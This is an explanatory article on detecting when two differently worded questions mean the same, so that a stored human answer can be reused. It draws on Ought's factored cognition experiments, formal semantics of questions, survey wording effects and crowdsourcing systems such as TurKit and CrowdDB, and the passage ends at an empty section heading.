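# Detecting when two questions mean the same, so that a person's stored answer can be reused

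## Why one person's answer might serve several questions

Matching questions by meaning is the task of deciding whether a new question asks for the same thing as an earlier one, even though the words differ. A program that can do this can return the earlier answer and spare a second person the work. This is useful for help forums, where users often post the same problems, and for companies that pay people to answer short questions in bulk. It could also help in AI safety research, where some proposals involve splitting one hard problem into a great many small questions and giving each to a different person. The number of questions can grow very fast, and repeated work may make such a scheme impractical.

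The idea of reusing answers in that setting comes from Ought, a non-profit research lab that studies how to delegate reasoning to machine learning systems. Its early work centred on "factored cognition", which means breaking difficult thinking into small, mostly independent tasks.

### A tree of short questions

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which the lab Ought published in March 2018, starts with a worker who has 15 minutes to solve a short task. That is too little time to read a book and explain why a character acted as he did, so the worker may pose sub-questions. Other workers answer these under the same limit and may pose sub-questions of their own, which forms a tree with the original question at its root. A budget keeps the tree finite, and each worker decides how much of the remainder a sub-question may use.

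A worker doesn't need to see the whole tree, only the context: the question, any notes, the sub-answers so far and the remaining budget. Andreas Stuhlmüller explained the reason for this isolation in a May 2018 talk for Ought. If each context goes to a different person for only a short time, no unrecorded thinking builds up in anyone's head. The written record then holds all the information passed between steps, and a machine could in principle learn to imitate the steps.

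The taxonomy illustrates the process with the question "What is 351 * 5019?", which four people work on. The first worker asks "What is 300 * 5019?" and receives 1505700, then asks "What is 50 * 5019?" and receives 250950. Finally, the worker asks for the sum of those two numbers and the remaining 5019, and receives 1761669.

Suppose a worker in another part of the tree wants the total price of 5019 items at 300 dollars each, and writes "Multiply 5019 by 300". The question goes to a fifth person, who works out 1505700 again. Neither asker could have prevented this, because the isolation that makes the reasoning easy to inspect also keeps workers from agreeing on a common wording. We should therefore expect rewordings in such a tree.

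Arithmetic is a toy case, since a calculator could do it, but real trees take a lot of human work. Ought (2018) found that reading comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group answered them in pieces. In an extreme case, reported in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on a single tree over more than two months without reaching an answer at the root. Neither update reports how many questions repeated earlier ones, so it is unknown how much work reuse would have saved.

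The number of workers a match saves also depends on where it falls in the tree. If every worker asks three sub-questions, down to a fourth layer of workers who answer directly, the tree needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 workers. A stored answer to a question in the bottom layer saves one worker, while a stored answer to a question just below the root saves 13, because the 12 workers beneath it are no longer needed either. Stuhlmüller made the related point in his talk that where the number of steps grows exponentially, automating even 90% of individual steps would not be enough, and a practical system has to automate whole subtrees.

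### Looking before asking

The simplest way to reuse human work is memoisation, a standard programming technique in which a program saves the result of a computation and looks it up the next time the same input arrives. Stuhlmüller proposed it as the first step towards automating the workers. Write H for the worker, c for a context and M for a table of past contexts and responses. The procedure is then:

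1. When a context c comes up, look for c in M.
2. If M has an entry for c, use the saved response and ask nobody.
3. Otherwise show c to a worker, save the response H(c) in M, and use it.

Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line prototype released in 2018, caches people's responses and reuses one only when the text of the new context is identical to the text of an old one. Each saved response is a single action, such as posing a sub-question or sending a reply, so one lookup replaces one step of a worker's reasoning. Whole subtrees can still run without a person, because a reused action poses its sub-question in exactly the same words as before, and the cache then holds the next step as well.

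Exact matching can let a few stored answers cover many questions when the language is formal. Affable, Patchwork's successor, exported its cached human actions as readable program code. Its developer, Derek Elkins, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computation. According to Ought, working through two small expressions by hand was enough to automate the evaluation of every later one. This worked because one saved action could apply to many expressions through pointers, which are labels for content the worker has not opened.

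An exact-match cache misses questions that mean the same but are worded differently. It treats "What is 300 * 5019?" and "Multiply 5019 by 300" as unrelated, and even "What is 5019 * 300?" would not match the first. Small differences elsewhere in the context also prevent matches. Ought expected that showing workers their remaining budget would substantially reduce cache hits, since two otherwise identical contexts would then differ in one number.

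Memoisation also assumes that the worker is a pure function, meaning that the same context always produces the same response, whoever is working. For simplicity, Stuhlmüller assumed that all workers are essentially identical, while calling this idea "obviously false". In a later experiment, Ought (2020) asked at least four people to judge each step of a set of short arguments about film reviews, and their estimates of how likely the same step was to hold varied widely. So when a question calls for judgement, a second person might have given a different answer from the stored one, even to identical wording.

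### One sentence in 2018 and what followed

Near the end of the taxonomy, Ought suggested going beyond exact matches with "automation that learns when two natural-language questions are likely to be semantically identical". It did not develop the idea further there. Ought listed it among mechanisms outside the taxonomy's scope, because the taxonomy was mainly about what a system of short-term workers could achieve in theory, and saving human work does not affect that.

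Reusing answers matters a good deal in a practical system because it saves human labour. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, the design the lab chose to pursue, included caching as an easy way to do this. In its July 2018 update, Ought planned to put off extensive experiments until it had a web app with cache-based automation. The update also described a separate project to predict people's slow, considered judgements from their quick ones, which had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for little scientific gain. The lab decided to resume that project only with data from its factored cognition experiments, the larger of which were to come after the web app.

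Ought ran its experiments without a cache. By the end of 2018 it had held seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants, in a web app called Mosaic that had no automation. Elkins had written notes on possible extensions of the cache, but Ought had not tidied them for publication and did not consider it a priority. In March 2019 the lab switched participants from building answers out of sub-answers to breaking down the evaluation of answers that experts had already supplied. Ought said one reason was that building answers to any interesting question required extremely large trees. Reusing answers would have been another way to address this problem, though the new method also produced large trees.

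There is no public sign that anyone at Ought built the learned matcher. The progress reports of 2018 and 2019 don't describe one, and none of the titles in Ought's *Updates*, a list that runs from July 2018 to the lab's last major announcement, concerns matching questions. The closest thing is a prediction scheme, listed as future work for the Patchwork software, that would treat some contexts as "sufficiently similar" even if their budgets differ. An unreported prototype remains possible, given Elkins's unpublished notes.

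Meanwhile, language models were taking over the workers' role. In 2019 the lab trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break questions into sub-questions, and the resulting system correctly answered about 30% of one set of complex web questions. Ought finished its evaluation experiments with human participants at the end of that year and turned to Elicit, which was first a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant. In October 2022 it released the *Interactive Composition Explorer* (Ought, 2022), a programming library for writing question trees as programs, along with a tutorial. The library can run the same program with people, with a model, or with both. The tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), uses a model to answer by default, and a person answers only if the user selects that mode.

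Ought switched from human workers to language models even though the models were not yet as good as people. In August 2022 it described them as "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers". It said it left the early experiments behind because choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism, and because the findings seemed too dependent on the task to hold up elsewhere. Ought never explained why it took the matcher no further. A plausible reason is that a program for reusing people's answers is worth much less to a lab that sends its questions to a machine.

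### Caches that match by meaning

The working systems closest to Ought's idea are semantic caches for language models. A company that runs a chatbot receives many questions that differ only in wording, and each one costs money to answer. A semantic cache stores past questions with the model's answers. When a new question arrives, the cache searches for a stored question that seems to mean the same and, if it finds one, returns the old answer without running the model.

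Most such caches compare questions through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with only two, "How tall is Mont Blanc?" might become (0.80, 0.10), "What is the height of Mont Blanc?" (0.79, 0.12) and "Who first climbed Mont Blanc?" (0.30, 0.70). The program uses the distance between two embeddings, or a model that reads both questions together, to compute a score for how likely or how strongly the questions seem to match. A pair counts as a match if its score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the first two Mont Blanc questions would match if they scored 0.96, but a pair that scored 0.70 would not.

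The main difference from Ought's setting is that a model usually produces a fresh answer in seconds and at little cost, while a worker may need 15 minutes. Each correct reuse of a human answer therefore saves far more, so it makes sense to put more effort into finding a match, for instance by having a large language model examine every promising pair. But reuse is harder to check with human answers. A chatbot's operator can cheaply generate a new answer and compare it with the stored one, whereas getting a new human answer uses up the time that the cache was meant to save. Results from semantic caches are therefore informative about how well programs recognise rewordings, but much less so about when reusing a human answer is worth the risk.

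### Measuring a matcher

A program that matches questions can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it treats two different questions as the same. For example, "What is 300 * 5019?" and "What is 300 * 5091?" look almost identical, but a program that reuses the first answer for the second returns 1505700 instead of 1527300. In a missed match, the program treats equivalent questions as different, so it sends "Multiply 5019 by 300" to a new worker even though the answer is already stored.

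Two standard measures correspond to these errors. Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, and recall is the share of truly equivalent pairs that the program finds:

precision = correct matches / all declared matches

recall = correct matches / all equivalent pairs

Imagine 1,000 pairs of questions, of which 40 are equivalent. A program marks 30 pairs as matches, and 27 of those are correct. Its precision is 27/30, or 90%, and its recall is 27/40, or 67.5%. It made 3 false matches and missed 13 real ones. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, would be a poor guide because a program that never marked a match would still be correct on 960 of the 1,000 pairs.

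Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, since the program then accepts only the pairs it scores highest. The film-review experiment shows the same trade-off in telling true claims from false ones. With settings that Ought chose after the fact to favour precision, 11 of 49 claims passed as true on the group's judgements, and 10 of the 11 were true. Precision was therefore 91%, but recall was only 42%, because 14 of the 24 true claims did not pass. Under other settings, recall rose to 50% and precision fell to 60%.

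Ought wanted high precision first, then as much recall as it could get. The same priorities suit the reuse of human answers, because a false match puts a wrong answer into the tree, where it can mislead workers who have no reason to doubt it, while a missed match wastes at most the work of answering the question afresh. Even at 90% precision, one reused answer in ten belongs to a different question. How many such errors a system can tolerate depends on what the answers are for. Its designers can set the limit in advance as an error budget, which is the largest share of all questions that may receive a wrongly reused answer.

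## What it means for two questions to be the same

Ought hoped for a program that would detect when two questions have the same meaning, but did not define "same meaning". Several possible definitions give different results in ordinary cases. "Who is coming to dinner?" and "Is Ann coming to dinner?" differ in meaning, but a stored guest list answers both. "Who is coming?" and "Who isn't coming?" ask for the same information, in a sense that logicians have made precise, but the answer "Ann" means opposite things for each. If a program stored "Ann" as the answer to one and reused it for the other, the host would be misinformed about whether Ann is coming.

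Under a logical definition, two questions are the same if whatever completely answers one also completely answers the other. Question entailment is one-way and holds if every answer to the stored question also answers the new one, at least in part. Under a practical definition, two questions are the same if the new asker could accept the stored answer. A statistical definition compares the answers that groups of workers give to each wording. The table applies all four definitions to the same pairs of questions.

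| Difference | Stored question → new question | Logical | Entailment | Practical | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | How tall is Mont Blanc? → What is the height of Mont Blanc? | same | yes | yes | same |
| Entity | How tall is Mont Blanc? → How tall is Monte Rosa? | different | no | no | different |
| Date | Who was US president in 1978? → Who was US president in 1979? | different | no | yes, by luck | same |
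| Stored question is broader | Who is coming to dinner? → Is Ann coming to dinner? | different | yes | yes | different |
| Yes/no against how many | Is anyone coming to dinner? → How many people are coming to dinner? | different | in part | only if nobody is coming | different |
| What "it" refers to | Is it open on Sundays? (a museum) → Is it open on Sundays? (a library) | different | no | only by luck | different |
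| Opposite wording | Who is coming to dinner? → Who isn't coming to dinner? | same | yes | after turning the answer round | same |
| Opposite verb | Should the US allow public speeches against democracy? → Should the US forbid them? | same | yes | doubtful, even after turning the answer round | different |

In the statistical column, only the bottom entry is based on survey data, and the others are expected results. The last two entries compare answers after reversing those to one question, so that "no" to allowing the speeches counts as the same answer as "yes" to forbidding them.

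### Sorting the possible worlds

The logical definition belongs to a theory of meaning in which a question sorts possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, into groups. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, put two worlds in the same group if the question has the same true and complete answer in both. Suppose only Ann and Bill might come to dinner. There are then four worlds to consider: both come, only Ann comes, only Bill comes, or neither does. The dinner questions sort them as follows:

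- "Who is coming?" gives four groups: {both}, {only Ann}, {only Bill}, {neither}.
- "Who isn't coming?" gives the same four groups.
- "How many people are coming?" gives three: {both}, {only Ann, only Bill}, {neither}.
- "Is Ann coming?" gives two: {both, only Ann}, {only Bill, neither}.
- "Is anyone coming?" gives two: {both, only Ann, only Bill}, {neither}.

Two questions are equivalent if they produce identical groups. In symbols, Q and R are equivalent if, for every pair of worlds w and v,

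Q has the same complete answer in w and v ⇔ R has the same complete answer in w and v

These groups also define a strict form of entailment. Q entails R if every group of Q fits inside a single group of R, so a complete answer to Q always settles R. "Who is coming?" entails every other question on the list. "Is anyone coming?" doesn't entail "How many people are coming?", because its "yes" group contains worlds with one guest and worlds with two.

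Equivalence in this sense doesn't guarantee that a stored answer will make sense as a reply to the new question. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out that "John and Mary" means opposite things as a reply to who will go to a party and as a reply to who will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* notes that "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?" have the same complete answers, but "yes" is a sensible reply only to the first. Both problems come from storing a fragment whose meaning depends on the question. A full sentence, such as "The door is open", could be reused.

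Arithmetic is a more serious problem for this definition. Mathematical truths are usually taken to hold in every possible world, so "What is 300 * 5019?" has the answer 1505700 in all of them. The question therefore puts all worlds in one group. "What is 300 * 5091?" does the same, so the definition makes the two questions equivalent even though their answers differ by 21,600. Applying the definition to a tree like Ought's requires allowing situations that a worker who hasn't done the multiplication can't yet rule out, including some that are mathematically impossible.

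The theory also assumes that each world has exactly one complete answer, but people don't treat every question that way. A tourist who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper wants the name of one shop, whereas the complete answer would list every shop in town that sells them. With a question like "If Ann comes, will Bill come too?", the answers "if she comes, he will" and "if she comes, he won't" are both true on a natural reading when Ann stays at home, so they don't sort the worlds into separate groups.

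Inquisitive semantics, a later theory, handles such questions by dropping the requirement that answers exclude one another. It identifies a question's meaning with its resolution conditions, which are all the pieces of information that would resolve it. Two questions are then equivalent if exactly the same information resolves both. Ciardelli (2017) argues in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions* that this approach keeps the elegance of sorting worlds into groups while applying to more kinds of question. But the two door questions are still equivalent in the basic version of the theory.

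### Answers that serve in one direction

A stored answer can often be reused even when the two questions aren't equivalent. A worker who wants to know whether Ann is coming can use a stored guest list, but a worker who wants the guest list can't get it from "Yes, Ann is coming". So it matters which question was answered first, and a program that computes one symmetrical score for "Who is coming?" and "Is Ann coming?" loses that information.

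Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019), in *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering*, gave a one-way definition for health questions at the US National Library of Medicine. They wanted to answer new questions from the public with answers that trusted sources had already published. By their definition, question A entails question B when every answer to B also answers A, fully or partly. In one of their examples, a 75-year-old who has had ringing in the ears for about twenty years asks for the latest news about it. This question entails "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?" because any answer to the general question completely answers the personal one.

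The two literatures use "entails" in opposite directions. If a stored answer about tinnitus also answers the new question, Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman would say that the new question entails the stored one, while Groenendijk and Stokhof would say that the stored question entails the new one. If a programmer gives the questions in the wrong order to a model trained on medical pairs, the system can approve reusing a stored answer that doesn't answer the new question.

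Allowing partial answers makes the medical definition much looser than strict entailment. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks how to begin caring for a mother with Alzheimer's disease, and what financial help exists for people on fixed incomes. The matched question asks only what resources are available for Alzheimer's caregivers, so its answer may not cover financial help. A person browsing a health website can notice the omission and search again, but a worker in a question tree can do so only if enough budget remains for another sub-question.

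Taken literally, the definition would also let "Is anyone coming to dinner?" serve a worker who wants to know how many people are coming. "No" would mean that the number is zero, but "yes" would only rule out zero. In their paper's introduction, Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman give a stricter version that requires "a correct answer" and doesn't mention partial ones. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of language models on clinical text, includes their task and still uses the looser "complete or partial" wording to define it.

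The looseness is needed because people add details that don't affect the answer. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman discuss a request for cold medications for a 30-year-old woman. They want a system to match it with a general request for cold medications, but not with a request for medications for a 30-year-old woman. The system should therefore ignore her age and sex but not her cold. The wording doesn't show which details can be ignored, and this depends on the case. If the woman had added that she was pregnant, a general list of cold medicines might be dangerous.

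### What the new asker can use

The practical definition of sameness starts from what the answer is for. In Ought's taxonomy, a worker's job is to "return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you", meaning the worker who posed the sub-question. A good answer is therefore fitted to one asker. In one of Ought's examples, a worker can't tell which unit the asker needs, asks a sub-question about the wider computation, and learns that square metres would be best. An answer in square metres may be awkward for a later asker working in acres, even if the two questions match word for word.

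Philosophers disagree about whether a reply must be useful to count as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with the question "Who is Hong Oak Yun?". David Braun holds that any information about her counts, including the fact that she is over three inches tall. Steven Boër and William Lycan hold that knowing who she is requires information relevant to the context. Whichever view is right about language, a store of reusable answers has to use Boër and Lycan's standard, because a worker told only that she is over three inches tall will have to ask again.

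Whether an answer settles a question also depends on what the asker already knows. If the stored answer to "Who is coming to dinner?" is "The same people as last week", it settles the question only for someone who knows who came last week. Groenendijk and Stokhof make this precise by treating what an asker knows as the set of possible worlds the asker hasn't ruled out. A statement answers the question for that asker if, once the asker accepts it, the question has the same complete answer in every remaining world.

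They also show that an answer that settled the question for one person also settles it for anyone who knows everything that person knew, provided the answer is consistent with what the new asker knows. It may not settle the question for someone who knows less. The direction of reuse therefore matters here too, and it is safer to pass an answer from a less informed asker to a better informed one than the reverse. An answer such as "Ann and Bill are coming, and nobody else" avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the first asker already knew.

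### Context as part of the question

"Is it open on Sundays?" has no definite meaning until we know what "it" refers to. In a similar case from Ought's taxonomy, a worker asks for the size of a football field and then asks "What about a soccer field?". The reply is 7,140 square metres. If the earlier question had been about length, the same words would have needed an answer in metres.

Some questions leave their time or place unstated. "Who is the US president?" has had many correct answers, and the answer to "When does the sun set?" varies from town to town. Other questions leave open how much detail the asker wants. A tourist who asks where Italian newspapers are sold needs only one shop, but a distributor who asks the same question to plan deliveries needs all of them. The full list could be reused for the tourist, but an answer naming one shop would mislead the distributor.

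"Why" questions depend on context less visibly. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that such a question isn't fully posed until we know which alternatives the asker has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Art, a vegan with a chocolate allergy, who ate fruit for dessert. The answer is that he is a vegan if the asker wonders why he didn't eat ice cream, and that he is allergic if the asker wonders why he didn't eat chocolate, but both askers might write only "Why did Art eat fruit for dessert?" This matters particularly for factored cognition because one of Ought's sample tasks is to explain why a character in a book acted in a certain way.

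A matcher therefore has to compare questions together with their contexts, but requiring the whole context to match would be too strict, as the example of the remaining budget showed. The hard part is deciding which parts of a context affect the answer. A worker who sees only one context can't easily tell which details another asker would need.

### When equivalent wordings get different answers

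Under the statistical definition, two wordings are equivalent for a set of workers if randomly assigned groups of them, each given one wording, answer in the same proportions. This definition needs no theory of meaning. But people disagree even when they read identical words, as Ought found with its film reviews, so the difference between groups given different wordings should be compared with the difference between two groups given the same wording. The wordings are not equivalent if the first difference is larger.

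Survey researchers have run this test for decades and call it a split-ballot experiment. In the best-known one, published by Donald Rugg in 1941, half of the respondents were asked "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half were asked the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". 62% said that the United States should not allow the speeches, but only 46% said that it should forbid them (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Investigating variation in replicability*). The two percentages should be about equal if refusing to allow something is the same as forbidding it, as it seems to be.

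Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column for CBS News, gives 75% and 54% for the same experiment. The likeliest reason is that her figures leave out people with no opinion. She also collects later results:

- In the US General Social Survey of 1989, 32% said that the law should not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% said that it should forbid them.
- In New Zealand in the same year, 31% disagreed that the law should forbid public speeches promoting racism, but only 13% agreed that it should allow them.
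- On a speech by an admitted communist, again in the 1989 General Social Survey, the gap disappeared: 35% would not allow it and 34% would forbid it.

Frankovic describes double-digit gaps as the exception among wording experiments, but the forbid/allow effect is well established. It was one of the ten findings that held up consistently when Klein and colleagues repeated 13 findings from psychology with 6,344 participants in 36 samples.

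A defender of the logical definition could reply that "forbid" and "not allow" don't mean quite the same thing, and that the surveys reveal a difference logicians overlooked. Frankovic suggests that "forbid" is a strong negative and that "allow" may imply approval. *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook figure about the study, quotes Rugg's view that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

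That reply is harder to make about an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, also among the ten findings that held up. Participants imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group received the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The numbers are identical, so logical equivalence is much harder to dispute, but people tended to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

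The two definitions also give different results when questions have different meanings but the same answer. Workers would answer "Jimmy Carter" to both "Who was US president in 1978?" and "Who was US president in 1979?", but only because no new president took office in between. A program that learned from such pairs to ignore a one-year difference would reuse the wrong answer when the president had changed between the two years.

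Rugg's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often an answer reused across the two wordings would be wrong. Suppose a program turns each stored "no" to allowing the speeches into a "yes" to forbidding them. If the two halves of the sample held similar views, at most 46 of every 62 people who said "no" would also have said "yes" to the other wording. The converted answer would be wrong for at least 16 of the 62, or about a quarter.

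Reuse looks less harmful when compared with asking somebody new. If we count each respondent as either opposing the speeches or not, two people who both heard "allow" would match about 53% of the time, two who both heard "forbid" about 50%, and one of each about 49%. On a question that divides people this evenly, who is asked matters far more than which verb is used. On a factual question that nearly everyone answers alike, any visible fall in agreement would be a warning against reuse.

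The context of a question can also change people's answers, even when the wording stays the same. Klein and colleagues confirmed two such effects. In the first, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first considered whether communist countries should admit American ones. The repeat experiment asked about North Korea instead of communist countries. In the second, people reported different amounts of television viewing depending on the range of answer options. Fewer said they watched more than two and a half hours a day when that was the top option than when the scale started there. Workers in a question tree see earlier sub-questions and sub-answers above their own, so similar effects could easily arise.

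The statistical test requires far too many answers to be a routine check. By the usual formula, an experimenter would need about 150 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Rugg's. That is about 300 answers, and reusing a stored answer saves collecting only one. The test makes more sense on a sample of common rewordings, or to find out which kinds of question are sensitive to phrasing.

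### Why "close enough" does not carry along a chain

If A is logically equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Strict entailment carries along a chain in the same way. Once partial answers count, however, it stops doing so, as these three questions show:

1. Where is your father?
2. Where are your father and mother?
3. Where is your mother?

A stored answer to question 1 partly answers question 2, and an answer to question 2 completely answers question 3. But we learn nothing about where the mother is from knowing that the father is in Leeds, so the answer to question 1 doesn't help answer question 3.

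Small tolerances add up in a similar way. Suppose the temperature in a town was 14°C at noon, 16°C at two o'clock and 18°C at four, and askers accept an error of two degrees. The noon answer will do for two o'clock, and the two o'clock answer will do for four, but the noon answer is four degrees out by four o'clock and can't be reused.

The same difficulty came up in the theory of questions. Some accounts link two possible worlds if the people in a conversation don't care about the difference between them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people may not care how world A differs from B, or how B differs from C, and still care how A differs from C. In 2009 Groenendijk and Salvador Mascarenhas each proposed dropping the requirement that if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. Their system worked better for simple cases but failed for questions offering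 three or more alternatives, and this failure helped motivate inquisitive semantics.

A program that reuses human answers should compare each new question with the question a worker actually answered. Suppose a worker answered a question about noon, and the program reused that answer for two o'clock. When the same question arrives about four o'clock, the program should compare it with the noon question, even though the two o'clock question looks like a closer match. Otherwise each reuse can add a little more error, and a store that merges all the questions in such a chain may give one answer to questions that nobody would have matched directly.

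## Storing human answers and rewriting questions so that more of them match exactly

A program that reuses answers stores each one under a key built from its question. When a new question arrives, the program builds a key for it in the same way and checks whether the store holds an identical one. How the program builds keys therefore determines which questions count as the same. If it first removes differences that don't affect the answer, more questions will match exactly. The risk is that it also removes a difference that affects the answer.

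### What the key has to include

Ought's proposed scheme stores a worker's next action, so the question alone is not enough for a key. A worker who breaks up "What is 351 * 5019?" poses three sub-questions, starting with "What is 300 * 5019?", and then replies, so the same question leads to four different actions. A program that stored the first action under the question alone would repeat that sub-question at every step and never finish. The key therefore has to include the sub-answers. It also has to include notes, because a note such as "the figure for 50 looks wrong" would change a sensible worker's next step. The budget can matter too, since a worker with plenty left can pose another sub-question but one with nothing left has to answer at once.

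In general, the key must contain everything the worker could see, because any of it might have influenced the action. Showing the worker less is therefore a safe way to get more matches. If the page described the budget only as "ample" or "nearly spent", many contexts that now differ only in the exact amount would become identical, and no worker could have relied on the hidden number. Showing the exact budget and leaving it out of the key would produce even more matches, but the program would sometimes reuse an action that made sense only with a much larger budget.

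The layout of the page also affects how often contexts repeat. In *Networks of Workspaces*, Ought leaned towards letting workers edit free text, but acknowledged that such edits are harder to automate than a list of commands and their results. Two workers recording the same thought will seldom type the same sentence. Ought decided to ignore this difficulty for the time being and build for its human contributors.

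### Two systems that reuse paid answers

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do short tasks, often for a few cents. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) presented a toolkit for programs that call on these workers partway through a computation, for instance to sort a list by asking which of two items is better. Such a program may run for days, and if it crashes halfway, the programmer doesn't want to pay for the same answers twice.

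TurKit uses a method called crash-and-rerun. The program saves the result of every costly step in a database. After a crash, it restarts from the beginning and reuses the saved results until it reaches a step that has none. It also crashes by design when a worker hasn't finished, and tries again later.

TurKit looks up each saved result by the step's position in the run, so the seventh saved result goes to the seventh costly step. This works only if the program takes the same steps in the same order every time, so TurKit also saves random choices and stops if the program no longer matches the record.

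Two identical questions at different points in a TurKit program have different keys, so the programmer pays for both. That is reasonable when the programmer wants a second opinion, but it means answers would not be reused across the branches of a question tree. TurKit saves time and money when a script is rerun. Little and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments, which had cost $364.85 for 29,731 pieces of work. The answer to a one-cent task took four minutes on average to arrive, whereas the largest script could replay all 956 of its tasks in 10.6 seconds. Anyone with a script and its database can also repeat the experiment without paying workers.

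*CrowdDB* (Franklin, Kossmann and colleagues, 2011) describes a database that collects missing information from people. A programmer can mark a column, such as the web address of each university department, as one that workers may fill in. When a query first needs a missing address, CrowdDB sends the question to several workers, takes the majority answer and writes it into the table, where later queries can read it. Once workers have judged whether two names, such as "IBM" and "Big Blue", refer to the same company, CrowdDB also stores their judgment and doesn't send out that pair again.

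CrowdDB comes closer to what a question tree needs, because its key identifies what is being asked about (a particular department and column), so two very different queries can use the same human answer. But when workers supply the keys themselves, for example by adding new professors to a table, CrowdDB recognises a duplicate only if two workers type the name identically. Franklin and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic to expect. CrowdDB's forms reduce the problem by suggesting existing entries as the worker types.

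A question tree could suggest past questions to askers in the same way, and every accepted suggestion would be an exact match. However, the suggestions would show workers text from elsewhere in the tree, which isolating workers is meant to prevent.

### Pointers and the length of a list

Pointers safely increase the number of exact matches because they hide content before the worker acts. If an asker writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?". Whatever that worker does before opening a label is valid for every pair of numbers. "What is [5019] * [300]?" produces the same context, but "Multiply [5019] by [300]" doesn't, because the brackets hide only the numbers and the phrasing still differs.

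Here the program reuses the worker's action rather than the answer. If the worker's first step is to ask "Is #1 equal to 1?", that step suits 300 * 5091 just as well. The final answer still depends on the numbers, so the program won't return 1505700 for the wrong multiplication.

Ought illustrates the benefit with a method for finding the length of a list that the worker never sees in full. It takes off one item, asks for the length of what remains, and adds one. Only six contexts can arise:

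| What the worker sees | Next action |
|---|---|
| What is the length of list #1? | Ask "Is #1 empty?" |
| The same, with the answer "Yes" | Reply 0 |
| The same, with the answer "No" | Ask "What is the remainder of list #1?" |
| "No", and the remainder #2 | Ask "What is the length of list #2?" |
| "No", the remainder #2 and its length #3 | Ask "What is 1 + #3?" |
| "No", the remainder #2, its length #3 and the sum #4 | Reply #4 |

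A list with anything in it takes five actions, which are all those in the table except "Reply 0". An empty list takes two. A list of n items leads to n non-empty lists, each one item shorter than the last, and then to an empty one, so without a cache people perform

5n + 2 actions

That makes 17 actions for three items and 502 for a hundred. With a cache, six human answers are enough for a list of any length. A one-item list takes 5 + 2 = 7 actions, two of which share the opening context, so it passes through all six contexts. Once those six answers are stored, no list needs a person for these steps.

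This count depends on three assumptions. The budget must stay out of the key, because each layer has a smaller budget than the one above, so including it would mean that none of the 5n + 2 contexts repeat within a list. Labels must restart from #1 for each new worker, or the next person would get the question about list #2 with different text. The first worker's method must also be right, because the cache repeats it for every later list.

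The count also leaves out the helper questions, and the one that does addition is hard to automate. Checking whether a list is empty and finding what follows its first item soon become automatic if opening a list reveals only "item #1, followed by list #2". But a worker who receives "What is 1 + #3?" has to open #3 to do the addition. The number inside might be 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each is a new context, so a list of a hundred items needs a hundred different additions unless a calculator does them.

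Opening a pointer adds its content to the context, and after that a stored action can be reused only where the content is the same. Ought's taxonomy also gives the example of the request "Summarize the book #1". The first action, opening #1, is the same for every book. The worker then reads "Who is John Galt?", and any later action applies only to books that open with that line. Pointers therefore help most with procedures that treat all content alike, such as counting or sorting, and much less with questions that require someone to read the content.

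The same property is useful when only part of the input changes. For a conversation with a user, Ought suggested running the whole tree again after each message, with the longer transcript behind the same label. Steps that neither open the transcript nor receive an answer that depends on it can reuse their stored answers.

Askers also have to hide the same parts for their questions to match. "What is [300 * 5019]?" reaches the next worker as "What is #1?", which doesn't match "What is #1 * #2?". Ought mentioned that a program could learn when to hide values, but the taxonomy doesn't develop the idea.

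Storing actions exactly lets people inspect them. Ought reported that Elkins read the exported code to check what Affable had learned. A learned score for whether two questions match is much harder to check this way.

### Meta-execution

An exact-match store, however large, contains actions only for contexts that a worker has already seen, so a question with one unfamiliar word still needs a person. Ought concluded that caching by itself "can never result in full automation of responses in new contexts", and that such automation would require meta-execution.

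In meta-execution, the system replaces the whole context a worker would normally see with a pointer, and asks a second tree of workers, "What action should we take in context #1?" They open the context a little at a time. In Ought's example, a question splits into its first word and the remaining words, and the first word splits into its first letter, "R", and the remaining letters. Each worker sees a tiny fragment, and such fragments recur often, so the store gradually accumulates an action for most of them. In principle, the system could then combine stored actions to answer a question that nobody has asked before.

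Such a tree might reduce "Multiply 5019 by 300" and "What is 300 * 5019?" to the same steps without a separate program for matching questions, but only because workers had earlier spelled out, in very small steps, how to read both phrasings. People would still have to do the work of understanding language at least once.

Ought therefore expected meta-execution to begin with a long period in which every ordinary action required a lot of work one level up, before anything ran without people. It also noted that this work depends on the basic system running fairly smoothly. For both reasons, it left meta-execution out of its proposed design. It saw little harm in the delay, since workers could move to the higher level once the basic system was in place.

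### Inferring which part can vary

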